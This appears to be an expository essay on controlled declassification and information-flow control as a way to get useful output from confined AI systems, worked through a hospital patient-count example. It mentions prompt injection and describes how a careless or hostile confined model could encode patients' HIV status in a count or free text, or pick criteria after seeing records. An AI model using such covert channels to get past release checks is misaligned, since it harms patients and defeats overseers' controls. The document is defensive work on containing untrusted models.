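# Controlled declassification as a model for useful output from restricted AI systems

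## Confinement, labels and the need to release something

Declassification is the deliberate release of some protected information while the rest stays protected. A hospital that publishes how many patients it treated last year, but not their names, has declassified the total. Endorsement is the corresponding operation for trust, in which someone decides to treat data from a doubtful source as reliable. Researchers in programming-language security have studied both operations for more than twenty years, mostly to check that ordinary programs do not leak passwords, salaries or medical files. Since 2024, engineers have also built them into language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads documents, makes plans and calls tools such as email or a database.

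The two operations bear on a practical problem with AI. An organisation may confine a model because the model holds secrets, because nobody trusts it, or for both reasons. A confined system that releases nothing cannot leak or do damage, but it is also useless. Any channel that lets answers out can also carry secrets or harmful output.

### Lampson's customer, service and bill

The problem is older than AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described it for programs that share one computer. A customer program gives data to a service program, such as a tax calculator, that someone else wrote and owns. Lampson assumed that the service cannot read or change anything the customer has not given it. The service may still fail to perform as advertised, or it may leak the customer's data to its owner. Bad output gives the customer evidence for a restitution claim, but a leak usually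 leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he wanted a solution that would work for any program.

Lampson then listed ways a service could leak data to its owner. It can remember the data until the owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send a message. If two programs can open the same file, one can signal to the other through whether the file is busy. A service can also vary its load on the machine, which the owner's program can detect as changes in speed. The owner also has to receive a copy of the bill, and a service that draws up its own bill can encode data in the amount, so that $41.17 means one thing and $41.18 another. Lampson thought a strict format for bills would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes much more.

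Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel and the load on the machine as a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication. (Files and similar objects were storage channels, which he thought fairly easy to deal with once found.) The legitimate channel is awkward because the arrangement does not work without it. Total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program, would be sufficient, but Lampson judged it "quite impractical". His remedy for the bill was to let the customer work out the price from published rates and the owner accept or reject the job, as with a purchase order. He also gave a less demanding option for covert channels, which was to limit a channel's capacity, the most information in bits that it can carry, and tolerate the remaining leakage.

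The purchase-order trick does not work for the answer itself, because a customer who could work out the answer alone would not need the service. To get useful output from a confined program, somebody therefore has to release a value that the program determined. With AI, there is the added problem that nobody can inspect the program in the way Lampson had in mind for trusted software. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, applies the 1973 setting to AI agents and points out that learnt agents generally have no complete specification of their behaviour, which makes exhaustive certification difficult in practice.

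### Labels and how they combine

Ordinary access control does not solve the problem either. It decides which programs may open a file, but as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, it does not control what a program does with the contents afterwards. Using it safely would therefore require already knowing which programs will not leak. Information flow control instead attaches labels to the data, tracks them through the computation and blocks any flow they forbid.

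A confidentiality label marks who may learn a piece of data, and an integrity label marks whether an attacker may have influenced it. In the simplest case, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies such labels to language-model agents to record who may observe data and what sources influenced it.

The mathematics dates from 1976, when Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out a relation between labels that one can read as "may flow to" and write as ⊑. Public ⊑ secret holds, since copying a public fact into a secret file does no harm. The reverse does not hold. Denning derived the properties of the relation from a demand for consistency:

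- Every label may flow to itself, because copying a variable onto itself is trivially safe.
- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. Otherwise two permitted copies in a row would achieve what a single copy may not.
- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ A, then A and B are the same label, because a system has no use for both.

When a computation combines data labelled A with data labelled B, the result carries their join, written A ⊔ B. This is the least restrictive label to which both A and B may flow. The sum of a public number and a secret number is therefore secret. Denning gives the example of a system with medical, financial and criminal records, in which anything computed from medical and financial data together may go only to places that may hold both. A finite set of labels forms a lattice if it has a lowest element and every pair of labels has a join.

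Tracking copies of data does not catch every leak. Suppose the one-line program "if a = 0 then b := 0" runs with b starting at 1. Anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never happened. Denning called this an implicit flow. A system that labels b only when something writes to it will miss the flow whenever a is not zero.

The same machinery works for integrity. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba with the observation that confidentiality keeps information from flowing to the wrong destinations, while integrity keeps it from flowing in from the wrong sources. Trusted ⊑ untrusted holds, and the join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted, so a result computed from any untrusted input is itself untrusted. Sabelfeld and Myers also note that the parallel is limited, because a program can damage the integrity of its data without any outside interference, just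 by computing wrongly. A trusted label therefore means that no attacker influenced the value, but the value may still be wrong.

Putting the two kinds of label together gives four combinations. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, describe each by what an attacker can do with data that carries it:

| Label | Attacker can read it | Attacker can modify it | Example |
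|---|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | yes | no | a hospital's visiting hours |
| Public, untrusted | yes | yes | an email from a stranger |
| Secret, trusted | no | no | a record written by a hospital doctor |
| Secret, untrusted | no | yes | a summary of that record, written to the stranger's instructions |

Public, trusted data is at the bottom of the ordering and may flow anywhere. Secret, untrusted data is at the top and may flow only to places with the same label. Between them are public, untrusted data and secret, trusted data, neither of which may flow to the other. Their join, the label for anything derived from both, is the top. A model that reads a stranger's email and a confidential record in the same conversation therefore ends up with the most restrictive label.

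Current systems work roughly this way. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use the same four labels for language-model agents, and give a conversation the join of the labels of everything sent to it. The agents in *Language-Based Agent Control* likewise carry a running label that combines the labels of everything they have read. In one example, a program fetches a page from phony.com, which adds that site to the label, and the next attempt to write to a destination that requires the user's own integrity stops with an error. Such labels only become more restrictive, so outputs eventually carry labels too restrictive for their intended use. Sabelfeld and Myers describe this problem, called label creep, as a known weakness of systems that track labels at run time.

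### Noninterference, and why useful programs violate it

The standard guarantee of properly enforced labels is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* for groups of users on a shared machine. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Formally, removing the first group's commands from any sequence of commands must leave the second group's output unchanged. SRI, where the two worked, describes the theory as a successful formal basis for military multilevel security, in which users with a high clearance must not be able to pass any information down to users with a lower one.

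For a single program one compares two runs. Write f(p, s) for the public output of a program with public input p and secret input s. The program satisfies noninterference if

f(p, s) = f(p, s′) for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′.

In words, changing the secrets changes nothing that an observer of public data can see. The integrity version has the same shape. Write g(t, u) for the trusted output of a program with trusted input t and untrusted input u, and require

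g(t, u) = g(t, u′) for every t and every pair of untrusted inputs u and u′.

Myers and colleagues cover both at once, for any lattice. Let M₁ and M₂ be two states of the computer's memory, let c be a program, and let ℓ be a label. Then c satisfies noninterference if, for every ℓ, M₁ and M₂,

M₁ =ℓ M₂ implies ⟨M₁, c⟩ ≈ℓ ⟨M₂, c⟩.

The left side means that the two memories agree on all data whose label may flow to ℓ. The right side means that an observer at level ℓ cannot tell the two runs apart. Their definition ignores how long a run takes and excludes pairs in which one run never finishes, so it does not cover some of Lampson's covert channels. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of the possible outputs instead of single outputs.

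If a program has this property, the confinement problem is solved for its visible results. In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning offered their program checker for that purpose, as a way to prove that supposedly nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential input.

Many useful programs do not have this property. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives the example of a statistics office that publishes the average from a secret database of salaries. If there are ten salaries and one rises by 1,000, the published average rises by 100. The equation fails because a change in the secret data has changed the public output, even though the program's whole purpose is to publish the average.

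Their password checker violates noninterference in a way that better programming cannot fix. Here p is the user's guess and s is the stored password. For the same guess, the program replies "yes" under one stored password and "no" under another. A "no" also reveals something, because the user learns one string that is not the password. A checker that satisfied noninterference would have to give the same reply whatever the stored password was, so it could not check guesses.

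Strict integrity is just as impractical. Myers and colleagues describe a seller of information who lets any buyer choose between two confidential items. The buyer is untrusted, but the seller's program must act on the buyer's choice to make the sale.

### Declassification and endorsement

The solution is to keep noninterference as the rule and mark the exceptions. Myers and colleagues add an operation declassify(e, ℓ) to a small programming language. It returns the value of the expression e unchanged but gives it the label ℓ, which lowers its confidentiality from secret to public. Declassifying the average salary, for example, changes only where the program may send it. Their operation endorse(e, ℓ) does the same for integrity, changing the label from untrusted to trusted. Both operations are commonly called downgrading because they move data down the lattice, towards the label that may flow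 anywhere. Goguen and Meseguer had already allowed for downgrading in 1982, with a conditional form of noninterference that applies only when a stated condition is met.

A program can declassify a value that is harmful to release or endorse one that is false, because neither operation checks anything by itself. Sabelfeld and Sands ask whether an attacker can take over the release mechanism and extract more than intended. Much of the later theory consists of various conditions that rule this out. One is robust declassification, under which an attacker cannot influence what a program releases or whether it releases anything.

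The marking gives a reviewer a short list of places to examine. A release point is where a system declassifies, endorses or refuses the output of its restricted part. In a program with no downgrading, the labels alone enforce the policy, but if there is some, the reviewer can check whether the exception at each release point is justified.

### Two reasons to restrict an AI

People tend to conflate two quite different worries about a confined model. The first is about confidentiality. The model has read secrets and anything it writes may depend on them, so its output is labeled secret, and somebody has to declassify it before an outsider sees it. The second is about integrity. The model's output should not influence the world unchecked, so it is labeled untrusted, and somebody has to endorse it before a person or a program acts on it. These worries correspond fairly well to Lampson's two injuries,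 the service that leaks and the service that does not perform as advertised.

A model's output can be untrusted because of what the model has read or because of the model itself. The standard example of the first is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly obeys text in the data it reads as an instruction. For example, an email assistant might forward the inbox because a line in a web page said to do so. Even if the model is well made, its output is untrusted because an attacker has influenced it. If someone doubts the model's own aims or training, everything it writes is untrusted, whatever it has read.

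Either worry can occur alone. A model that writes code for an open-source project, with no access to anything private, produces public but untrusted output. If a company trusts a model that reads only the company's files, the output is secret but trusted.

### A hospital and a clinical trial

Both worries arise in this case. A hospital runs a confined language model with access to 1,000 patient records. An outside researcher recruiting for a clinical trial emails the hospital a list of criteria (an age range, a diagnosis, no history of some other illness) and asks how many patients meet them. The model must read the email, check the records and report a number. Data is "public" here if the researcher may learn it, and "secret" otherwise.

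| Item | Confidentiality | Integrity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 patient records | secret | trusted | Hospital staff wrote them, and outsiders may not read them. |
| The hospital's standing instructions to the model | public | trusted | Staff wrote them, and they contain nothing about patients. |
| The researcher's email, with the criteria | public | untrusted | The researcher already knows what it contains, and anyone can send an email. |
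| The model's conversation, once it has read all of these | secret | untrusted | This is the join of the three labels above. |
| The count the model reports | secret | untrusted | It comes out of that conversation. |
| Whether and when the model answers | secret | untrusted | The same conversation determines this too. |
| The program at the release point | public | trusted | The hospital's engineers wrote it, and it contains no patient data. |
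| The reply to the researcher | must be public | must be trusted | The researcher will read it, and the hospital sends it in its own name. |

Two of these labels rest on assumptions. The records are trusted only if staff wrote every word of them, since an attacker could have written the text in a letter from outside or a form that the patient filled in. The table leaves out the model, but the count's label depends on whether the hospital trusts it. If it does, the count is untrusted only because of the email, and would be trusted if a hospital doctor typed in the criteria instead. Otherwise, the count is untrusted whoever asks.

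Like Lampson's bill, the count is a short value in a strict format that the confined program chooses and an outsider has to receive. The count starts out secret and untrusted, but the reply has to be public and trusted. No permitted flow leads from the first to the second, so the hospital can answer the researcher only if it both declassifies and endorses the count.

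## What may be released, where and when

Before the hospital declassifies the patient count, it needs a policy that permits the count and nothing else about the patients. Researchers have proposed many definitions of what such a policy should guarantee. Sabelfeld and Sands sorted them along four dimensions: what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. (They also considered "how" and "why", but thought that the other dimensions covered "how" and that "why" was a matter for the design stage, before anyone writes code.)

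A policy can be strict along one dimension and leave another unrestricted. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a policy that releases at most four digits of a card number with each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits can request different ones each time and get a 16-digit number in four purchases. Security researchers call this laundering, the use of a permitted release to extract more than its designer intended. Robust declassification addresses who controls the release, which here means the attacker's choice of digits. The definitions below cover the other three dimensions.

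### What an attacker can tell apart

Suppose the secret is a whole number. One way to describe what an attacker knows about it is to group together all the values that the attacker cannot tell apart. Mathematically, this grouping is an equivalence relation on the possible secrets. Sabelfeld and Sands use three examples:

- All puts every number in one group, so the attacker knows nothing.
- Parity puts the even numbers in one group and the odd numbers in another, so the attacker knows at most whether the secret is even or odd.
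- Id puts each number in a group of its own, so the attacker knows the secret exactly.

To show that a program leaks no more than the parity, one assumes that the attacker already knows the parity and proves that the output adds nothing. With f(p, s) again standing for the public output, the requirement is

m Parity n implies f(p, m) = f(p, n), for every p, m and n.

Replacing Parity with All requires the output to be the same for every pair of secrets, which is ordinary noninterference. Replacing it with Id gives a requirement that every program meets. For the statistics office that publishes an average salary, two payrolls of the same length belong to the same group if they have the same average. The number of groups is a rough measure of how much a program can leak.

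### Delimited release

Writing out an equivalence relation for every secret would be tedious. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, let the programmer specify it with ordinary expressions instead. They call every expression that appears inside a declassify operation an escape hatch, and the escape hatches together form the policy. Let e₁, …, eₙ be the escape hatches of a program c that declassifies to public. Then c satisfies delimited release if, for all starting memories M₁ and M₂ that agree on public data,

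eᵢ(M₁) = eᵢ(M₂) for every i implies that c produces the same public results from M₁ and M₂.

The definition leaves out runs that never finish. If a program has no escape hatches, delimited release is the same as noninterference.

The formula evaluates the escape hatches in the memory as it was before the program started, which rules out laundering. Suppose an office has two employees who earn 20,000 and 30,000, and a program declassifies their average. If the two swap salaries, the average is still 25,000, so the published figure must not change, and in the original program it doesn't. But suppose someone adds a line that overwrites the second salary with the first before the program takes the average. The program then publishes the first employee's exact salary, which is 20,000 before the swap and 30,000 after it. The escape hatch had the same value in both starting memories but the public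 results differ, so the program violates delimited release.

Sabelfeld and Myers also describe a more efficient attack, on an electronic wallet. The balance is secret, while the price of an item and the total spent so far are public. An honest purchase runs this code:

```
if declassify(balance ≥ price)
then balance := balance − price; spent := spent + price
```

The shop learns whether the customer can afford the item, which it has to know. But an attacker can run the same code in a loop. If the balance is a number of n bits (binary digits), the attacker sets the total spent to zero and then tries the prices 2ⁿ⁻¹, 2ⁿ⁻², and so on down to 1. With four bits and a balance of 11, the loop runs as follows:

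| Price | Balance before | Balance ≥ price? | Balance after | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | yes | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | no | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | yes | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0 | 11 |

The public total now equals the original balance. Each comparison revealed one binary digit (11 is 1011 in binary), so a 32-bit balance takes only 32 comparisons. The attack also empties the wallet, though that is an integrity problem.

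The loop violates delimited release. When the price variable initially holds 8, a customer with a starting balance of either 10 or 11 can afford the item, so the escape hatch has the same value in both cases. However, the loop ends with a public total of 10 in one case and 11 in the other.

Sabelfeld and Myers provide a type system, a set of rules that a compiler can check without running the program. For each piece of code, it collects the set U of variables the code updates and the set D of variables that occur inside its escape hatches. When one piece of code follows another, the rules forbid any overlap between U for the first and D for the second. A loop body can run repeatedly, so its own U and D must not overlap either. A single purchase passes the check because it tests the balance before updating it. The attack fails the check because its loop body updates the balance and the price,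 which both occur in the escape hatch.

They proved that every program that passes these rules satisfies delimited release. However, the rules also reject some safe programs, such as one that replaces a secret number with its parity and then declassifies the result. This program reveals less than the escape hatch allows, but the rules reject it because it updates the variable before declassifying it.

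Two honest purchases in a row also fail. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, point out that customers want to use a wallet repeatedly, even though enough purchases could reveal the whole balance. They suggest that a policy should refer to the balance at the start of a session instead of the start of the program, but leave the details to future work.

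Delimited release also ignores how hard it is to compute a secret from what is released. Suppose a program may release the hash of a password, a scrambled version that is meant to be infeasible to reverse. If no two passwords have the same hash, the hash determines the password, so the definition also allows the program to publish the password itself, as Sabelfeld and Sands observe. This is correct in terms of information, but nobody who permits the release of a hash intends it.

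### Policies that name a function

*Downgrading Policies and Relaxed Noninterference* (Li and Zdancewic, 2005) tries to preserve such differences by using functions as labels. Each secret carries a set of functions, and a program may release the result of applying one of them to the secret. A constant function makes the data fully secret, because its result is the same whatever the data is. The identity function, which returns its input, makes the data public.

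The label changes during the computation. In one of their examples, a program may release a secret only by hashing it, taking the lowest 64 bits of the hash and comparing them with a public value. Once the program has computed the hash, the remaining policy is to take the lowest 64 bits and compare them. After it takes those bits, only the comparison remains, and its result is public. If the program instead divides the hash by 3 and keeps the remainder, the policy permits no further steps towards release, so the remainder stays secret.

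Li and Zdancewic call their guarantee relaxed noninterference. Any program that passes their type checker, and whose result is public, is equivalent to one of the form

f(n₁(s₁), …, nₖ(sₖ)),

where s₁, …, sₖ are secrets, each nᵢ is a function that the policy permits for sᵢ, and f does not mention any secret. All the information that f gets about the secrets therefore comes through the permitted functions.

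For a password, the permitted function takes a guess and returns whether it is right, and f may call it any number of times. Li and Zdancewic give a program that tries 0, then 1, then 2, and returns the first number that matches. This program satisfies the policy but reveals the whole password. They note that the attack takes exponentially long: an n-bit password needs up to 2ⁿ equality tests, whereas the wallet attack needs n comparisons. For 32 bits, that is about 4.3 billion tests compared with 32. The slowness protects a long random password but not a four-digit PIN, which has only 10,000 possibilities.

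Li and Zdancewic acknowledge this limit. Their framework checks that a program respects the policy, but the user must judge whether the policy is safe. Sabelfeld and Sands object that permitting equality tests lets an attacker eventually learn as much as permitting everything. Relaxed noninterference separates the two policies only because Li and Zdancewic chose a narrow notion of program equivalence, and Sabelfeld and Sands find no clear semantic reason for that choice. Some restriction is necessary, though, because under the usual notion the guessing loop is equivalent to the password, so any use of the password would count as public.

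### Where release happens

A policy about what a program may release can leave the place of release open. Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007), in *Localized Delimited Release*, give this example, in which h is secret, l is public and c is some code that does not change h:

```
l := h; c; l := declassify(h)
```

The first assignment copies the secret before the program declassifies it. Delimited release permits this because h is an escape hatch and the definition does not depend on where the hatch appears. If h is a document for sale and c collects the payment, the buyer can read the document without paying.

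A desirable policy is that secrets leave the system only through a declassifier, a designated part of that system. Ordinary labels cannot express this policy because the relation "may flow to" is transitive. If information may flow from secret to the declassifier and from the declassifier to public, it may also flow directly from secret to public. Intransitive noninterference permits the first two flows but forbids the direct one.

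Researchers first used intransitive noninterference for abstract descriptions of whole systems, and Mantel and Sands adapted it to programs in *Controlled Declassification based on Intransitive Noninterference*. They keep the usual lattice of security levels, add a separate list of permitted exceptions, and allow those exceptions only at specially marked assignments. The check compares runs of a program from two memories that agree on public data. Ordinary steps must preserve that agreement, while a marked step may break it only by revealing information from the level named in the exception. The comparison starts again after each step, so an earlier release does not permit a later leak.

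This lets a reviewer concentrate on the marked lines, but it doesn't control what they release. Askarov and Sabelfeld compare a password checker that runs declassify(password = guess) with one that runs declassify(password). Definitions that consider only location accept both. Delimited release is not automatically better at catching a change from the first to the second, because the edit also changes the escape hatch and therefore the policy. It helps to keep the permitted expressions in a separate list that the programmer cannot edit unnoticed, an option Sabelfeld and Myers mention.

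Localized delimited release combines the two dimensions. At each point in the program, both runs must show the same public data if the expressions declassified so far have the same values in the two starting memories. The early copy of h is therefore a violation, since the program has not yet declassified anything.

### When release happens

Sabelfeld and Sands found three kinds of policy about time. One kind guarantees that an attacker cannot learn the whole secret in less than some amount of computing time, usually stated relative to the secret's length. Another keeps the probability of telling two secrets apart below a small constant. The third makes release depend on another event, such as when a seller releases a software key only after confirming payment.

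Event-based policies are the most relevant to a hospital. Chong and Myers, whose work Sabelfeld and Sands discuss, attach conditions to a variable's label, and each condition must hold when the program performs the corresponding declassification. The condition must not depend on a secret. If a clinic sends a letter only when a test is positive, anyone who sees the envelope arrive learns the result, however carefully the clinic controls the contents.

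Askarov and Sabelfeld's *Gradual Release* states the general requirement in terms of the attacker's knowledge, defined as the set of secret inputs that could have produced the outputs seen so far. This set may shrink only when a declassification occurs.

Banerjee and colleagues add limits on how much each release may reveal and under what conditions. In their main example, a clinic's bookkeeper sends a patient's diagnosis to an insurance representative. The policy permits releasing the diagnosis but not the doctor's notes. Before the release, the record must be the latest version, a doctor must have committed to the diagnosis, the program must have written an entry in the audit log, and the bookkeeper and the representative must both have valid credentials. The program declassifies the diagnosis in a single assignment, which copies it into the insurer's record.

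An ordinary type checker examines everything except the assignment that releases the diagnosis. A program verifier then shows that this assignment reveals nothing else and that all the conditions for release hold on every path leading to it. Only a few lines need this more demanding proof. The policy jointly controls what is released, where and when, and the method works because the assignment is ordinary code with a known meaning.

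### Four checks on a definition

Many definitions of secure declassification exist, and a new one can easily look reasonable while still permitting a leak. Sabelfeld and Sands proposed four principles as sanity checks. For each principle, the table gives a short program on which some published definition violates it. In these programs, h is secret, l is public, and square brackets mark a declassifying assignment.

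| Principle | Requirement | Program | Definition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | Replacing code that contains no declassification with equivalent code does not change whether a program is secure. | l := f(h), rewritten as l := h, where f returns its input | Admissibility |
| Conservativity | A program with no declassification is secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference. | if h > h then l := 0 | Noninterference "until" |
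| Monotonicity of release | Adding a declassification to a secure program does not make it insecure. | if h = 42 then [l := l] else l := l | Intransitive noninterference, as Mantel and Sands define it |
| Non-occlusion | A declassification does not hide some other leak. | if true then l := h × h else l := declassify(h × h) | Delimited release |

Dam and Giambiagi proposed admissibility, which permits release only through functions that the policy names. In the first program, the policy names f, so l := f(h) is secure and l := h is not, even though the two assignments do the same thing.

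The second program changes l only if a number is greater than itself, so l never changes and nothing leaks. Chong and Myers define noninterference "until" for their conditional labels, and the definition covers only programs that pass a type checker. The checker still rejects the second program because it assigns to a public variable under a secret condition.

The third program does nothing either, since both branches assign l to itself. But Mantel and Sands's definition in effect assumes that an attacker can observe whether a declassification takes place, which here would reveal whether h is 42. The definition therefore rejects the program, although it would accept it without the brackets. Mantel and Reinhard (2007) fixed this in *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security* by allowing a declassifying step in one run to correspond to an ordinary step in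 the other.

In the last program, the second branch never runs, but its escape hatch still counts as part of the policy, so the policy permits the unmarked leak in the first branch. Localized delimited release handles such cases correctly because an expression in dead code is never added to the set of released expressions. It fails monotonicity instead, as Askarov and Sabelfeld acknowledge.

Non-occlusion matters most in practice. Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate the principle with a deliberately bad definition of security, which they call naive release. Under this definition, a program is secure if, for any two runs that start with the same public data, either the runs look the same to the public or at least one of them executes a declassification. The definition meets the other three principles, but a program that declassifies the number 0 and then publishes every secret it holds would count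 as secure.

Non-occlusion is also the principle that nobody can formally verify in general. Mantel and Reinhard explain that a proof would need an independent definition of secure information flow to compare against, which is what they were trying to produce. Sabelfeld and Sands treat a failure to meet any of the four principles as a sign of a possible vulnerability that the designer should be able to explain, but they do not insist on all four in every case.

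### The patient count

The hospital's policy is easy to state as delimited release. Let R be the patient records, q the researcher's criteria, and count(R, q) the number of patients who meet them. For any two sets of records R and R′, the policy requires that

count(R, q) = count(R′, q) implies reply(R, q) = reply(R′, q).

In the original arrangement, the model reads the email and the records and writes a number, m(R, q), which is not guaranteed to be the correct count. Suppose 37 patients meet the criteria in both R and R′, and the only difference is whether one other patient, who does not meet them, has HIV. A model that reports 37 in one case and 38 in the other has leaked that patient's status, though both replies look ordinary. This can happen without malice, for example if the extra diagnosis makes the record longer and the model then miscounts.

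The policy limits what the output may depend on, so the output's accuracy does not matter. A program that always adds one to the true count satisfies the policy, as does one that rounds to the nearest ten. A model's errors threaten confidentiality when they depend on details of the records that cannot be inferred from the true count.

Controlling where and when a number is released does not stop a false one from getting out. The number goes through the release point, and the hospital could require an ethics committee to approve the trial before any number is released. The false 38 would meet both conditions. It would also pass a check that the reply is a whole number between 0 and 1,000.

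Putting declassify around the model's answer does not help either. If the release program stores the answer in a variable x and then runs declassify(x), it has already computed x from the records, much as the salary attack overwrote the salaries before taking the average. Sabelfeld and Myers's type system would reject it. An engineer could make the model's entire computation the escape hatch, as declassify(m(R, q)), but this satisfies delimited release only trivially, because the policy then permits whatever number the model writes. A reviewer would have to know what function m is to find out what that policy releases, and nobody can write that function down in a useful form for a language model.

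The guarantee returns if trusted code computes the count. The model reads only the email and translates it into a structured query, such as an age between 40 and 65, one diagnosis code present and another absent. A short program written by the hospital's engineers then takes q as a public input and runs

```
reply := declassify(count(R, q))
```

The proof relies on the query q depending only on the email, so q is the same for R and R′. The replies are the counts, so if count(R, q) = count(R′, q), the replies are equal. The argument does not depend on how the model chose q, so it holds even if the model is careless or hostile. Such a model can choose the wrong criteria, or harmful ones (such as a description of a single named patient), but the reply will still be the count for the criteria in q.

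The model must write the query before it sees the records. Otherwise, if a certain patient has HIV, it could choose criteria that everyone meets, and if not, criteria that nobody meets. The trusted program would count correctly, but the published result, 1,000 or 0, would reveal whether the patient has HIV. Trusted code therefore restores the guarantee only if the inputs it gets from the model do not depend on the secrets.

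This solution also works only if ordinary code can search the records. The researcher wants patients with no history of a certain illness, and that history may appear only in a doctor's free-text notes, which is probably why the hospital wanted a language model. The hospital could run the model separately on each record, with no memory between runs, accept only yes or no, and let trusted code add up the answers. No single run could then set the whole total to encode one patient's details. But the model could still answer yes for patients with HIV instead of patients who meet the criteria, so the hospital would know only that the total was a sum of one yes-or-no answer per patient.

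## How much may be released: counting bits and bounding harm

The hospital cannot write down the function that a language model computes from 1,000 patient records, so it cannot prove that the model's answer depends only on permitted facts. But it can limit how many different answers can be released. If the release program passes only "yes" or "no", only two outputs are possible, whatever the model has read and whatever its objective. Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a program's output can reveal about its secrets, usually measured in bits, whereas noninterference only distinguishes between some leakage and none.

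A string of b binary digits can take 2ᵇ values, so an output with k possible values can carry at most log₂ k bits. This maximum is the output's channel capacity.

| Output | Possible values (k) | Capacity (log₂ k) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A count from 0 to 1,000 | 1,001 | 9.97 bits |
| A six-digit code | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| 500 tokens of free text | 100,000⁵⁰⁰ | about 8,300 bits |

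A language model builds text from tokens, which are words and pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a 500-token output carries up to about 8,300 bits. Sensible English uses only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so the actual amount may be much lower, but this is hard to prove for a model that picks its own words.

One patient's HIV status takes one bit to encode. A count from 0 to 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so a model that chooses the count freely could use it to encode the status of nine patients, which takes only 2⁹ = 512 values. A page of free text could encode the status of all 1,000 patients eight times over.

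### Average uncertainty and the chance of a correct guess

Capacity is a worst case. To measure what a particular program leaks, researchers compare an attacker's uncertainty about the secret before and after seeing the output. The traditional measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy,

H = Σ p(s) log₂ (1/p(s)),

where p(s) is the probability of the secret s. This is the average number of bits needed to transmit the secret with the best possible code. Shannon leakage is the average drop in H once the attacker sees the output.

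Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, argued that this average can hide a serious threat. Take a secret number of 64 binary digits, with all values equally likely. Smith compared two programs, which work out as follows at this size:

| Program | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the number afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes 1 | 8.17 bits | about 61 bits | about 1 in 8 |
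| Always publishes the last nine binary digits | 9 bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |

Shannon leakage ranks the program that publishes nine digits as slightly worse than the one that reveals the entire secret one time in eight, even though an attacker who sees the nine digits has almost no chance of guessing the rest.

Smith proposed directly measuring the attacker's chance of guessing the secret. Let V be the probability, before the attacker sees the output, that their best single guess is right, and let V′ be the average probability afterwards. Min-entropy leakage is log₂(V′/V). In the table, V is 1 in 2⁶⁴ for both programs.

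No single number covers every threat, as Smith acknowledged. A program that always publishes all but the last three binary digits also leaks 61 bits. If the attacker may guess eight times, this program is worse than the one that sometimes publishes everything, because eight guesses always suffice. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the program that sometimes publishes everything may be worse, because the attacker can wait until it does.

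### Why k answers multiply the chance by at most k

Suppose a deterministic program f has k possible outputs, and the attacker initially gives each secret s the probability p(s). The best guess is the likeliest secret, so V = max p(s). After seeing an output y, the attacker guesses the likeliest secret among those that produce y. Averaged over all the outputs, the chance of success is

V′ = Σ over y of max { p(s) : f(s) = y }.

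The sum has k terms, one for each output, and no term exceeds V. Therefore V′ ≤ kV, and the min-entropy leakage is at most log₂ k bits. Smith showed that the leakage is exactly log₂ k if all secrets are equally likely.

For example, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. If the attacker can first test one guess with a program that replies whether it is correct, the chance rises to 2 in 10,000.

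Language models choose their words partly at random, so the proof has to cover random programs too. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, showed that for any initial probabilities

V′ ≤ V × Σ over y of max P(y | s),

where P(y | s) is the probability of output y when the secret is s, and the maximum is over all secrets. Each of the k maxima is at most 1, so the factor is still at most k. The argument uses nothing about the model except the number of its possible outputs.

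### Partial guesses and what they are worth

Most attackers do not need the whole secret. Someone who wants one patient's HIV status does not need the other 999 records. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) therefore lets the analyst specify what each of the attacker's guesses is worth. A gain function can reward guessing part of a secret, a property of it or a value close to it.

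If gains are never negative, an answer with k possible values still multiplies the attacker's best expected gain by at most k, for every gain function and every set of initial probabilities. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014) explain in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that such a general bound is useful because nobody knows what a fact will be worth to an attacker in future. A person's favourite dish may be harmless to reveal today, but medical research could later link it to a disease.

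However, the effect of multiplying by k depends on the starting probability. In an example from the same paper, 1,000 users each have a random 10-bit password, and a program reveals the password of one user chosen at random. The chance of guessing all 1,000 passwords rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. The chance of guessing one user's password, when the attacker can choose which user, rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances increase by a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits.

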